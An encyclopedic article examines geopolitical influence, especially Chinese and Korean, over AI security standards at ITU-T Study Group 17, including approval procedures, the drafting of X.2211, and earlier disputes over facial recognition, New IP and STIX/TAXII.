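# Geopolitics and criticism of AI security standards at ITU-T Study Group 17

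## How Study Group 17 makes a security standard, and who can influence it

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and information technology. Its standardization sector, ITU-T, publishes technical standards called Recommendations and works through study groups of governments, companies and universities. Study Group 17 (SG17) is responsible for security, and AI security has been one of its main areas of work since 2025. Critics say that states and state-backed companies, especially Chinese ones, have too much influence over its Recommendations, and that these are used little compared with other bodies' standards. Much of the best-known criticism is about the ITU as a whole or other study groups, and may not apply to SG17.

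A Recommendation is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Governments care about ITU texts partly because World Trade Organization members are supposed to base their regulations on international standards. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) notes that many participants therefore concentrate on the three formal international standards bodies: the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

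### Members and their rights

Resolution 1 of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which meets every four years and sets up the study groups, sets out the rules of ITU-T. The ITU (2022) published the current version after the Geneva assembly, and its *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions* still lists that version, unrevised, among the 2024 editions.

Governments belong to the ITU as Member States. Companies and other organisations join ITU-T as Sector Members or, for a lower fee, as Associates of a single study group. Universities have their own membership category. The ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 410 people from 54 countries attended SG17's June 2026 meeting, where 42 Member States and 41 Sector Members were represented.

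Any of these members can submit a contribution, which may propose a new standard or a change to a few lines of a draft. Study groups mostly decide by consensus. Sector Members take part in that consensus when a group proposes a new subject or chooses how to approve a text. Outside experts invited by a chair may speak but take no part in decisions. Where the rules provide for a vote, only Member States can vote, so a company has no vote even on a Recommendation it largely wrote.

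### The course of X.2211

For example, X.2211, "Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems", began in August 2023 as a contribution that the ITU filed under *Proposal for new work item* (2023). A work item is a project that a study group has accepted. The proposal went to Question 15/17, one of SG17's standing subgroups. Each subgroup has its own subject and a rapporteur who leads it. The rapporteur submitted a version of the proposal to the meeting on 31 August and posted two revisions in the following days. The ITU registered the work item on 20 September. It now belongs to Question 16/17, which covers AI security.

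The ITU's page for *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023) lists four supporting members, all Korean: the Republic of Korea, Soonchunhyang University, the research institute ETRI, and KISA, the government's internet security agency. A Chinese company also contributed to the drafting. Korea filed the *1st Revised baseline text for X.sr-ai* (2024), which uses the draft's working name, on 6 February 2024. The next day, China Telecommunications Corporation, a state-owned operator, and Soonchunhyang University filed their own *Revised baseline text for X.sr-ai* (2024).

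In August 2024 Korea followed with a *Proposal for the 2nd revised baseline text for X.sr-ai* (2024). On the same day the Chinese phone maker Vivo submitted a *Proposal of new text on security threats for draft Recommendation X.sr-ai* (2024). Vivo and Soonchunhyang then jointly submitted a *Proposal of new text on security requirements for draft Recommendation X.sr-ai* (2025). Threats and requirements are the core of a document like X.2211, so a count of supporting members would miss the Chinese share in it altogether. Only members can open the filings and check which wording survived, so outsiders cannot tell how large that share is.

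The draft follows an AI system through six stages, from planning and data preparation to operation and maintenance. It lists the threats across these stages and sets requirements to counter them. The ITU describes it as more detailed than the high-level mitigations in a related document, ISO/IEC 27090.

In June 2026 the editors put a text forward under the heading *Determination* (2026) and revised it during the meeting. SG17 determined it on 10 June, which means the group considered it mature enough to send to governments. A determined draft is not yet a standard. On 9 October the ITU posted the circular for the *Member State consultation on Determined draft Recommendations* (2026), which covers X.2211 and 18 other drafts. On 2 December 2026 the ITU still listed X.2211 as under approval. Governments can decide whether to approve it at SG17's next full meeting, which runs from 20 to 29 January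 2027 in Geneva.

### What it takes to stop a text

X.2211 falls under the Traditional Approval Process (TAP), which ITU-T uses for texts that have policy or regulatory implications or whose scope is in doubt. Other texts normally go through the Alternative Approval Process (AAP). Recommendations approved through either process have the same status.

Under AAP, the study group "consents" to a draft and an online last call opens, during which both Member States and Sector Members can comment or object. The last call lasts four weeks, according to an ITU draft revision of the AAP rules, and the edition now in force left the process unchanged (ITU, 2024). AAP is much faster because it involves no formal consultation of governments.

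A draft must pass two steps under TAP. The first is a consultation on whether the study group may consider the draft for approval. Only Member States may reply, and at least 70% of the replies must be favourable. Governments that do not reply are not counted, so a draft with seven favourable replies out of ten goes forward. It also goes forward if no government replies.

The second requirement is much stricter. At the meeting, the Member State delegations' decision to approve the text "shall be unopposed", so one government's opposition is enough to stop it. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain, or let the text pass and have its reservation printed in a note to the Recommendation. It can also ask for more time, and if its government then lodges formal opposition within four weeks of the meeting, the text returns to the study group.

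Under TAP, a single delegation can block a standard, even if another member has filed a hundred contributions and supplied every editor. Despite claims to the contrary, neither China nor any other country can push a standard through this process by sheer volume.

The veto has limits. A delegation must attend the meeting to use it, and a government that doesn't attend can only reply to the consultation. If a study group has tried and failed to agree, the draft can go to the WTSA, which can approve it and where Member States can vote. The next assembly is due in 2028, on the four-year cycle.

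When members disagree about whether a draft belongs under TAP or AAP, Member States vote on it, so a majority could in principle move a text away from the procedure that lets a single state veto it. This is no longer possible for X.2211, because nobody can change the route of a determined draft. Governments have contested the choice of route elsewhere in ITU-T. In February, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States filed a *Request to change the Approval Procedure from AAP to TAP* (2026) for one draft in Study Group 2, which handles numbering and network management.

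One draft recently failed to gain SG17's approval under TAP. In February 2026 the ITU (2026) sent governments a form covering eleven drafts. For each draft, they could authorise SG17 to consider it, or refuse and give reasons and possible changes. Replies were due by 20 May. On 10 June SG17 approved ten of the drafts, but the ITU (2026) reported X.2210, *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking*, as "Not approved". Its supporting members were Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile. During the meeting, the *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026) went through three versions in six days.

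The ITU gave no reason for the outcome. A government may have objected, or the sponsors may have wanted more time, so the case is weak evidence of a veto. But the backing of three large Chinese companies was not enough to get the draft approved on schedule.

### Where influence enters

By the time a government can object, other members have chosen the subject and written most of the text. Their influence begins with the Questions, which set out what the group will study. At least four Member States or Sector Members must normally commit to work on a new Question, for instance by writing contributions, supplying rapporteurs or editors, or hosting meetings. This is easier for members with staff and money to spare. ITU-T's advisory group (TSAG) then reviews the proposal. The ITU (2026) announced new and revised SG17 Questions after TSAG's January session.

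Getting a project accepted within an existing Question is not hard. In June 2026 SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 new work items members proposed. Eighteen of those went to Question 16/17, and the ITU has marked 12 of the 18 for TAP. The other six are technical reports, which set no requirements and which SG17 can adopt by simple agreement. A member that expects a government to object to a Recommendation could propose a technical report first.

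Rapporteurs and editors have the most direct control over a text. The rapporteur runs the discussion, and the editors combine rival contributions into a single draft. X.2211 has five editors. Resolution 1 requires chairs, rapporteurs and editors to be impartial, but someone still has to choose between competing wordings, and members who send no one to the drafting sessions leave that choice to those who attend. Korean and Chinese members supplied about two thirds of the contributions to SG17's June 2026 meeting across all subjects.

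If a draft standard defines an AI system narrowly, whole classes of threat fall outside its requirements, and later texts may copy the definition. X.2211 takes its system model from ISO/IEC 27091 and adapts its life cycle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so some of its basic choices came from outside the ITU and its drafters had less freedom over definitions.

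Governments can also negotiate the procedure itself. Before the 2024 assembly, European governments asked through their regional telecommunications conference, CEPT, for the rules to stay unchanged (*Proposed retention of Resolution 1*, 2024). The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), the equivalent body for its region, wanted amendments. Its list of proposals (APT, 2024) gives a China Telecom address for the lead contact and names an Indian delegate as assistant. The assembly turned the proposal into an agreed "action" and left the resolution unchanged. The ITU is now studying a revision for 2028. It also plans to put a separate revision, of the study groups' working methods, to the advisory group for decision in February 2027 (ITU, 2026).

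### What outsiders can see

Anyone can look up a work item's status, summary, editors and supporting members. The titles, dates and authors of contributions, the circulars to governments, and SG17's meeting statistics are also public. The ITU's *Reports* page lists every determined draft by name.

Most of the documents behind these entries are closed. A reader needs a member's account to open the contributions to X.2211 or the determined text that the ITU (2026) filed in June. Governments' answers are also restricted. For an earlier SG17 consultation, the public can see the title *Reply results to TAP consultation* (2026) but not the replies. Participants occasionally share more, as when a Soonchunhyang University researcher presented the draft's outline at an ITU workshop in February 2024, in slides that anyone can read (Park (2024), in *Security requirements for AI systems*).

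Outside critics and defenders of SG17 therefore rely largely on counts of the documents each country's members filed. A one-line correction adds as much to the count as a complete draft, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the group accepted a document. They also cannot see which government, if any, delayed X.2210.

### The other standards bodies

Several other organisations write AI security standards, and SG17 keeps formal contact with some of them about X.2211. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write voluntary frameworks and guidelines, usually with a round of public comment. The best known in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework.

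ISO/IEC JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, which vote on International Standards and send experts, many of them company employees. Subcommittee 27 covers information security and subcommittee 42 covers AI. Nationality is visible in JTC 1 too. A March 2026 paper from one of subcommittee 27's working groups lists project editors with their countries (ISO/IEC, 2026).

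CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations. National standards bodies from across Europe send experts to it, and it writes European standards, including those meant to support the EU's AI Act.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) lets companies, public administrations and research bodies join directly. It issues reports, technical specifications and European Standards. Its AI security group published four reports in 2023, according to ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023*. In December 2025 ETSI issued a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on much the same subject as X.2211. This was about six months before SG17 determined its draft of X.2211.

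## China's growing part in ITU standards and the first criticism, 2012 to 2022

Chinese organisations had almost no part in running ITU-T at the start of the century. For the study period from 2001 to 2004, Teleanu counted 3 Chinese rapporteurs and 60 American ones. By 2021 there were 89 Chinese rapporteurs and 16 American ones. Over the same period, Western companies such as AT&T, BT and Siemens cut back their work at ITU-T. Governments had privatised and deregulated the telecoms industry, and many companies began to prefer private consortia, which work faster and don't require them to negotiate with states. Chinese companies filled much of the gap. Korean organisations also increased their leading roles of all kinds from 11 to 56.

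Critics, mostly in the United States and Europe, suspected that a state strategy was driving China's growing role in ITU standards. Most of their evidence was about ITU-T as a whole or study groups other than SG17.

### China Standards 2035 and the 2021 Outline

Western commentators often attributed the growth to China Standards 2035, a research project that they described as a plan. One thought the plan could lead to a "technological cold war", but China never issued such a plan. The national standards agency, SAC, commissioned the project, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering led it from January 2018. The researchers assessed the country's standards system and suggested improvements. According to Teleanu, they reportedly sent their findings to the State Council, China's cabinet, in February 2021. Some of their ideas met resistance in China, including a proposal to reduce the country's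 five types of standards to two, which would have upset the people who write the other three.

In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Standardization Development Outline. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study for the US government, treats the Outline as the culmination of the research project. In it, Chinese leaders encourage companies and experts to take part in international standards bodies and help write standards on sustainable cities, green finance and digital technology. They also want closer cooperation on standards with the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. They list AI among the technologies for standards research.

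The Outline also sets a goal of aligning 85% of China's domestic standards with international ones. That would mean adopting many standards that other countries helped write, as well as exporting Chinese ones. At the time, only about a third of the national standards SAC issued drew even partly on international standards.

Government agencies gave more specific instructions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wanted Chinese organisations to lead more than 100 international standards projects in 2021, and it named the ITU as one of the bodies where they should be more active. The government's 2020 guidelines for AI standards called for preliminary research in 20 key areas by 2021 and a first set of standards by 2023. Chinese leaders presented their policy as cooperation. In 2021 Premier Li Keqiang said that decoupling in science and supply chains would do no country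 any good.

Chinese authorities pay organisations to take part in standards work. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan (then less than $5,000), the highest rate on its scale, to any organisation that helped write an international standard. Central and regional governments reportedly pay up to a million yuan a year to companies that lead work in major standards bodies. Critics object that some of these schemes pay for proposals regardless of their quality or whether they are adopted. Exovera also cites reports that officials encourage members to split their submissions, which inflates the number submitted.

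The district's payment is too small to explain the standards work of a company like Huawei, since one standard can take years of drafting and travel. It may matter more to universities and small firms, which can join ITU-T cheaply. ITU-T had 13 Chinese academic members in 2019 and 37 in July 2022.

### What Exovera counted

The US National Defense Authorization Act of 2021 required NIST to commission the study. Exovera, which is owned by the American defence contractor SOS International, published it in August 2022. Its analysts took membership figures from archived copies of the ITU's website, and data on contributions and work items from the ITU's public records. They counted a contribution as Chinese if any Chinese organisation sponsored or co-sponsored it. They also read Chinese policy documents and the comments that American companies and trade associations sent to NIST.

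By this count, Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 448 contributions to ITU-T's study groups in 2012 (29% of the total) and 1,055 in 2021 (53%). The number of contributions without a Chinese sponsor therefore fell from about 1,110 to about 920. If that number had stayed the same, China's share in 2021 would still have been about 49%, so most of the increase in its share came from growth in Chinese contributions. The American share stayed between about 6% and 13%.

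Most of this growth came after 2018. China's share was 36% in both 2013 and 2018, then rose by more than 17 points in three years. The standardisation law that took effect in January 2018, under which state institutions must encourage participation abroad, may explain the rise. The Outline appeared in October 2021, too late to have caused it. The number of Chinese members of ITU-T also roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, to 95, and most of the new members were universities and associates.

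The share of contributions with a Chinese sponsor varied widely between study groups. In 2021 it was 80% in Study Group 16, which handled multimedia, and 64% in Study Group 15, which works on optical and home networks. Chinese members contributed nothing that year to Study Group 3, on economic and policy issues. SG17 was more typical. Exovera found that China's share there had generally stayed within about ten percentage points of its average across the study groups. If that average was close to the overall 53%, SG17's figure for 2021 was between about 43% and 63%.

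Exovera also found that 56 of 81 Questions (69%) had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur in the study period that began in 2017. The percentage is uncertain, because Teleanu counted 129 Questions in the same period. Chinese organisations chaired only two of the eleven study groups, as did Korean and Japanese ones. After 2022, Chinese organisations chaired one. Exovera's explanation is that Chinese members do best where places are unlimited. A study group has one chair, but any number of members can file contributions or support a work item.

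### Two percentages for the same work items

ITU-T had 2,766 work items in progress between 2017 and 2022, and Chinese organisations were supporting members of 646 of them, or 23%. However, 1,774 of the work items listed no supporting members. Chinese organisations supported 65% of the other 992.

Both percentages are correct, but they cover different sets of work items. The 23% is the minimum share of all work items with Chinese backing. The true share could be as high as 87%, because the items without a list of supporters may also have had Chinese backers. The 65% covers only the items with a list, which may not be typical. A critic who says that China backs two thirds of ITU-T's work is assuming that the listed items are typical.

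Neither figure measures who wrote the text. A Chinese company that backs a Korean proposal counts as much as one that drafts a standard alone. The count can also miss Chinese work, as it would with X.2211. Exovera left editors out of this calculation because there were too many to code by hand.

Eight organisations each supported more than 100 work items. Seven were Chinese, and the eighth was ETRI, a Korean research institute. Huawei supported the most, with 274, followed by the state-owned operators China Unicom and China Telecom. The seven Chinese totals add up to 1,344, more than twice the 646 work items that had at least one Chinese supporter, so these organisations must often have supported the same items. They may have coordinated, or they may simply have had similar interests as companies in the same industry.

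Exovera argues that backing more work items means getting more standards approved, because ITU-T rejects almost none. Only two of the 2,766 work items ended as "not approved", and neither had a Chinese sponsor. But when members abandon a work item, the ITU records it separately as "discontinued". The best-known Chinese failure of the period, a proposal on facial recognition, was discontinued.

### The facial recognition proposal

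In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents. ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, according to The Star's summary of the story, *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards, say leaked documents* (2019). One concern was that developing countries more often adopt ITU standards as policy, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* noted.

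The most criticized proposal came from China Telecom, which submitted it to Study Group 16. It set requirements for using facial recognition in video surveillance. A system would have to extract facial features from pictures and video, store them in a searchable database, and match one face against a library or two libraries against each other. The suggested uses ranged from searching for suspects to tracking people who often appeared in the same part of a shopping mall.

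European critics in particular objected that such systems could detect race, age and skin colour and so make discrimination easier. They also pointed out that the draft didn't clearly prohibit selling the biometric data. Others argued that legislators should deal with the subject, or that ISO and the IEC were better places for it. The draft had started on the faster AAP route. Several governments argued that it had policy implications, and in June 2020 ITU-T confirmed the draft's move to the stricter TAP. Study Group 16 dropped the draft in April 2021.

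The objectors had stopped the proposal that newspapers had covered, but similar ones attracted little notice. Teleanu found 33 work items with "surveillance" in their titles in that study period, all with editors from Chinese organisations. Study groups had approved 15 of them by November 2021 and were still working on 16. One Recommendation from 2019 describes how a user could search large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing or body features.

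### Huawei's New IP

The Internet Protocol, or IP, is the set of rules computers use to address and forward data on the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, maintains it. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and MIIT proposed to TSAG, ITU-T's advisory group, that ITU-T consider designing a new protocol system, which Huawei called New IP.

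New IP was more a proposal for research than a draft standard. Huawei described variable-length addresses, data packets carrying "contracts" that equipment along the route would enforce, and many networks joined by gateways instead of a single network. Huawei and its partners then asked Study Groups 11 and 13, which deal with protocols and future networks, to adopt new Questions on the subject, so the dispute was about what the groups should study.

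The IETF sent its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020) to TSAG in March. It saw no evidence that the internet needed a new top-down design, and it disputed several of the proposal's claims. Huawei and its partners had written, for example, that the current network was designed only for telephones and computers, although billions of other devices already used it. They had also treated satellite links as a new problem, although the IETF had published work on it in 1999. The IETF warned that replacing IP would split the internet into "network islands". It asked ITU-T not to accept changes to IP before the IETF had discussed them.

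Business groups also objected. In June 2020 USCIB, which represents American companies internationally, urged the US government to oppose New IP, and in November ETNO (2020), the association of European telecoms operators, came out against it. By then Huawei and its partners had renamed it "Future Vertical Communications Networks". In *Update on WTSA-20 Preparations and New IP*, Hogewoning complained that the new name made it less obvious that the proposal was about the internet. He worked for RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions.

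The most serious criticism of New IP was political. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, warned that the proposal would let any router identify which user was doing what. Huawei replied that the proposal had nothing to do with models of governance. It acknowledged a "shut-off protocol", but said this would let a network under attack send a request to the attacker's network to stop the traffic. Teleanu adds that internet providers can already identify users and cut them off. She also points to a project at the European standards institute ETSI that was equally incompatible with IP and received far less attention.

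Study Groups 11 and 13 didn't adopt the Questions. Teleanu reports that members could not reach consensus, while Exovera describes a vote in Study Group 13 in December 2020 and a ban on discussing the subject until March 2022. Teleanu's version fits better with how study groups usually decide. Some of the ideas may have survived, since members submitted papers on a "polymorphic network" to Study Group 13 in March 2021.

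Neither New IP nor the facial recognition proposal arose in SG17. Both failed, although large Chinese companies backed them and a ministry also backed New IP. The United States and its partners made an effort to stop these two proposals, out of hundreds with Chinese backing, and Exovera concludes that they can stop a proposal when they try.

### A Chinese Secretary-General

Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who had earlier run the office that supports ITU-T, was the ITU's Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. In March 2022 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* (Schaefer and Pletka, 2022), which called for resisting Beijing's influence at the organisation.

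Zhao's nationality is weak evidence of Chinese control over standards. A Secretary-General has no vote on a Recommendation, and both disputed proposals failed during his time in office. China's share of contributions barely changed during his first term. It rose sharply in his second, but so did the number of Chinese members able to contribute.

### From volume to control

Exovera writes that China has overwhelmed ITU-T with members and documents, but its analysts question how much influence this has given China. They cite complaints that Chinese members submit many low-quality proposals that solve no real problem, and a participant's remark that Chinese actors "rarely block anything". Both points come from Teleanu's anonymous interviews in 2021, so the two studies are not independent evidence for them. Some of her interviewees also said that Chinese proposals had improved in quality. Others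 said that every country submits weak proposals, but that non-Chinese members withdraw theirs more readily.

The remark about blocking is important because under TAP the Chinese government could stop any Recommendation it disliked. If it rarely does so, it is not using its strongest power over what ITU-T publishes. But with so few Western proposals, it may have had little it wanted to block.

Several American reviews were reassuring. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found "no cause for concern" about unfair Chinese influence. A draft letter by NSTAC (2022), a US presidential advisory committee, reported that experts had told it standards depend on the quality of technical contributions, not their number. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) was more cautious and called the extent of Chinese manipulation largely unknown. All three discussed standards bodies in general. The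 industry comments that Exovera reviewed mostly expressed confidence in the safeguards of ISO and the IEC, but singled out ITU-T as the body with the strongest Chinese state influence.

Exovera's best argument for real Chinese influence is that many of the documents Chinese members write are vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures, which set out the parts of a system and how they fit together. Later standards tend to build on these. An editor from the Chinese company FiberHome drafted ITU-T's vocabulary for smart cities, and Chinese editors led the work on the indicators for comparing them. The only editor working on ITU-T's roadmap for AI standards was also Chinese. Exovera gives good evidence of who wrote these documents, but little evidence of how far later standards followed them.

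Exovera's evidence on security, SG17's subject, is mixed. Chinese members filed five of the ten contributions to X.1811, a 2021 Recommendation on protecting 5G networks against quantum computers. Exovera also states that they wrote most of SG17's standards on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys using quantum physics. But it counts only 34 Chinese contributions among the 125 on that subject across ITU-T.

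## Who writes Study Group 17's AI security standards, 2023 to 2026

When Korean members proposed X.2211 in 2023, SG17 had no subgroup for AI. In 2024 the ITU held a workshop on generative AI, and that October governments at the WTSA adopted a resolution on AI standards. Arnaud Taddei, who has chaired SG17 since that assembly, said in TelecomTV's *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, an interview recorded in November 2025, that the ITU had found it very hard to launch AI work during this period. He said the technology was new and each country wanted to make sure the others didn't move too fast.

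After that, SG17's AI work grew quickly. Judging by the titles in the ITU's list, about 11 of the 40 work items SG17 accepted in April 2025 concerned AI, compared with about 17 of 55 in December 2025 and about 32 of 71 in June 2026.

### A Question for AI security

In April 2025 SG17 renewed the mandate of a correspondence group, which works between meetings, to plan SG17's AI security strategy. Taddei said that by November it had a 34-page draft strategy, and that SG17 had deliberately left some subjects to other standards bodies. In December SG17 closed the group and agreed to create Question 16/17, the ITU reported. The Question still needed a review by TSAG and a consultation of governments. The ITU announced the Question's approval in April 2026.

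Chinese members proposed two of the documents that helped set the direction of this work. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Unicom proposed XSTR.AIsec, a technical report on strategy for AI security standards. China Mobile proposed XSTR.se-AI, on how to evaluate the security of AI technology. SG17 accepted the strategy report as a work item in April 2025 and adopted both reports that December. In the same month it began work on a third report, XSTR.AIsmf, proposed by Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia, on managing AI security within an organisation.

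Some technical reports lead to Recommendations. In June 2026, six months after adopting China Mobile's report, SG17 accepted a work item for a Recommendation with evaluation guidelines on the same subject. Another report from December 2025 analysed threats to AI in connected devices, and SG17 started work on security guidelines for those devices in June. A member that writes a report can influence the standard before anyone has proposed it. SG17 has only just started drafting, so it is unclear how much of each report will remain in either text.

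SG17 held its first "content week", a set of drafting sessions and working-party meetings, in Geneva from 30 March to 2 April. According to the ITU, members provisionally accepted 11 AI projects there under Question 7/17, which covers application security. Nine of them moved to Question 16/17 in June, making up half of the 18 work items it gained that month.

Seven of the 18 new projects have AI agents in their titles. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for example by calling other software. The seven projects cover agents' data, how they coordinate and how they establish trust. Others deal with deepfake detection, robots and other physical AI systems, and language models that retrieve documents before answering. One of the six technical reports examines OpenClaw, an agent framework. The Dutch research organisation TNO proposed another, which assesses how useful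 language models could be for cyberattacks. China Telecom, China Mobile and ZTE jointly proposed a Recommendation on autonomous agents.

Several Questions share SG17's AI work, so a critic who counts only the documents of the new Question 16/17 would miss part of it. About 14 of the 32 AI projects accepted in June went to other Questions, including those on cloud computing, mobile networks and digital identity.

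### Counting contributions by country

The ITU publishes how many contributions each country submits to SG17's full meetings. The percentages in this table are shares of all contributions to each meeting.

| Meeting | Total | China | Korea | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2025 | 189 | 83 (44%) | 67 (35%) | 5.5 (3%) | 2.5 (1%) |
| December 2025 | 221 | 84.5 (38%) | 75.5 (34%) | 9 (4%) | 4 (2%) |
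| June 2026 | 221 | 72.6 (33%) | 78.3 (35%) | 18.5 (8%) | 1 (under 1%) |

In June 2026 Korea was the largest contributor, slightly ahead of China. Since April 2025, China's share had fallen by 11 percentage points, while the British share had nearly tripled. China and Korea together still supplied 68% of contributions, down from 79%.

Some of the apparent fall in Chinese activity may be due to the new timetable. SG17's subgroups dealt with 115 inputs during the spring content week, and the ITU's summary doesn't break them down by country. If Chinese members submitted many of them, the June figures would understate their role.

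Most of the figures include fractions because the ITU divides joint contributions among countries. It doesn't explain the rule, but equal shares would explain most of the fractions. For example, Broadcom's British subsidiary and the French company Schneider Electric jointly filed a paper on digital emblems, which presumably counted as half a contribution for each country. Under that rule, a paper filed jointly by several Chinese companies would count as one Chinese contribution.

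Exovera's 53% figure for 2021 covered all of ITU-T and counted joint documents in full. A paper from one Chinese and one Korean company would add one to China's total under that method, but should add only half under SG17's. China's share in June 2026 would therefore be at least 33% under Exovera's method. Comparing the two figures can't establish that Chinese influence fell from 53% to 33%.

The ITU's summary of the June meeting also gives the wrong share for the Asia-Pacific region. It lists the region's 172.9 contributions out of 221 as 83%, but the correct figure is 78%. The region's share in December was 83%, so someone may have copied the old percentage. The region's national figures also add up to one contribution less than its total. Neither error affects the shares for China and Korea.

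The country listed for a document is a rough guide to who produced it. Taddei works for Broadcom, an American company, but the ITU lists Broadcom's contributions under the United Kingdom because the company's British subsidiary files them. Broadcom accounted for at least 2.5 of the 18.5 British contributions in June, more than the one listed for the United States, so American companies contributed more to the meeting than the table shows.

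These counts cover all of SG17's subjects, from electric cars to quantum cryptography, so they don't show who writes its AI standards. The lists of individual documents give a partial answer. Seven of the last 50 contributions filed for the June meeting went to Question 16/17, six from Chinese organisations and one from TNO. Nine of the 50 newest contributions on the ITU's list in early November went to Question 16/17. Five were Chinese, and India's Department of Telecommunications filed the other four.

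China's two-thirds share of these 16 documents may not hold for all the AI texts. Korea had the most contributions overall, but only two of the last 50 in June were Korean, so Korean members must have filed most of theirs earlier. The lists show that Chinese state-owned operators and CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, regularly draft AI security texts. India has also become an active contributor on AI, which the national totals barely show.

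The Korean government is as open about its ambitions as the Chinese government. In June 2026 its science ministry announced that SG17 had accepted 14 new projects proposed by Korea, about a fifth of the total. Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Secures Leadership in International Standards for AI and 6G Security* presented this as part of a push for technological competitiveness. If the objection to China is its state ambition and large share of contributions, it applies to Korea too. Critics who treat the two countries differently need another reason, such as how much control each government has over its companies.

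### The dispute over STIX and TAXII

The clearest political dispute in SG17 in these years was over STIX and TAXII, two standards for sharing information on cyberattacks. STIX is a format for describing threats, including who is behind an attack and what methods they use. TAXII is a protocol for exchanging those descriptions between computers. OASIS, an industry consortium, had already published both and offered them to SG17 for adoption as Recommendations. They aren't AI standards, but they went through TAP, as most of SG17's AI drafts do.

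SG17 registered the STIX project in September 2022 under the working name X.stie. Canada, Korea and the United States supported it, according to the ITU's *Structured Threat Information Expression (STIE)* (2022). They also supported the TAXII project, X.taeii. SG17 determined the STIX draft in September 2023, and both drafts were due for approval at the meeting that ended on 1 March 2024.

Duncan Sparrell, an American consultant who co-edited the drafts, described the meeting to OASIS members two weeks later in *ITU TAXII uploaded* (2024). He wrote that Russia, Iran and China objected to examples that accused particular countries of attacks. He thought this was reasonable, and the editors removed the examples. All three governments also objected to the concept of a "threat actor", the usual term for a person or group that carries out attacks. China then switched to supporting STIX, but Russia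 and Iran continued to oppose it and gave that concept as their public reason.

The American delegation proposed postponing the matter until the next meeting, against Sparrell's advice. The ITU's *TSB Circular 194* (2024) records that SG17 deferred approval of both drafts. The group also deferred a third draft, on 5G networks, so a deferral alone doesn't prove a political dispute.

OASIS was willing to change the examples but not the basic terms. In *STIX and TAXII versions for re-submittal to ITU* (2024), OASIS's general counsel, James Bryce Clark, proposed correcting small errors and removing unnecessary references to attackers' motives. OASIS would "politely decline" changes to key definitions or to how the standards worked. Its members raised no objections, and it prepared the revised texts, including the 435-page STIX document, for SG17's September meeting. Sparrell warned that the Russian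 and Iranian delegations had been very good at exploiting loopholes, and that a late filing would give them a reason to ask for more time.

SG17 didn't approve the drafts but kept STIX on its programme so that it could determine the text again later. Russia filed *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.1221 (X.stie)* (2025) in March 2025, and South Africa submitted *Contribution to ITU-T X.1221 (X.stie)* (2025) that November. OASIS wrote to SG17 about the status of both drafts. In May 2026 Taddei filed a paper, closed to the public, with his views on the drafts.

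SG17 ended both work items at its June 2026 meeting and informed OASIS by letter (ITU, 2026). SG17 gave no reason for the decision in its public records. At the same meeting, it reassigned the STIX draft's number, X.1221, to a draft on minimum security controls. OASIS's own versions of STIX and TAXII remain in force, so companies can still use them.

No reason was given for the outcome, so it doesn't prove there was a Russian or Iranian veto. Sparrell's account does show that Russia, Iran and China wanted changes for political reasons, and that China was the most willing to compromise. He had a stake in the dispute because he edited the drafts and opposed the delay, but that makes his account more credible where he credits China and accepts one of its complaints.

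In an email that Sparrell forwarded, an American official complained that Russia had opposed three of the four drafts under TAP in Study Group 2. The exception came from China and was based on a Chinese standard. If Russia regularly did this, its vetoes could benefit Chinese members without China having to use its own. But the email describes only four drafts in another study group, from one side's point of view, and SG17 has approved many drafts from other countries.

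### Taddei's reply on geopolitics

In the TelecomTV interview, Taddei said he had seen no geopolitical problem in his study group. He said that at his first full meeting as chair, in April 2025, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had helped China establish its AI work items "simply because they were good", and that China had in turn helped Western members with the standards for sharing threat information. He acknowledged that some members considered terms such as "threat actor" inappropriate for the United Nations, but called the discussion a great example of building consensus.

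Sparrell's account supports part of this, since China did eventually support STIX. But Taddei didn't mention that China had first objected, or that Russia and Iran had continued to oppose the text. Russia filed its paper on the text's "critical issues" for the same April 2025 meeting that he presented as a model of cooperation. Seven months after the interview, both work items were gone. Governments may well have cooperated on AI while disagreeing about threat information, but the dispute over threat information appears to have been geopolitical.

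There isn't enough public evidence to confirm that Western governments helped the Chinese AI projects. By Taddei's figures, SG17 accepted 40 of the 46 new work items proposed at that meeting, so most projects would have succeeded without special help. But the high acceptance rate makes it unlikely that Western governments were trying to keep Chinese AI proposals out.

Taddei also has reasons to give a favourable account. He is responsible for attracting members to SG17, and he said its main problem was failing to promote its work. His employer contributes to its drafts. But he attends the closed meetings, which outside critics can judge only from lists of titles.

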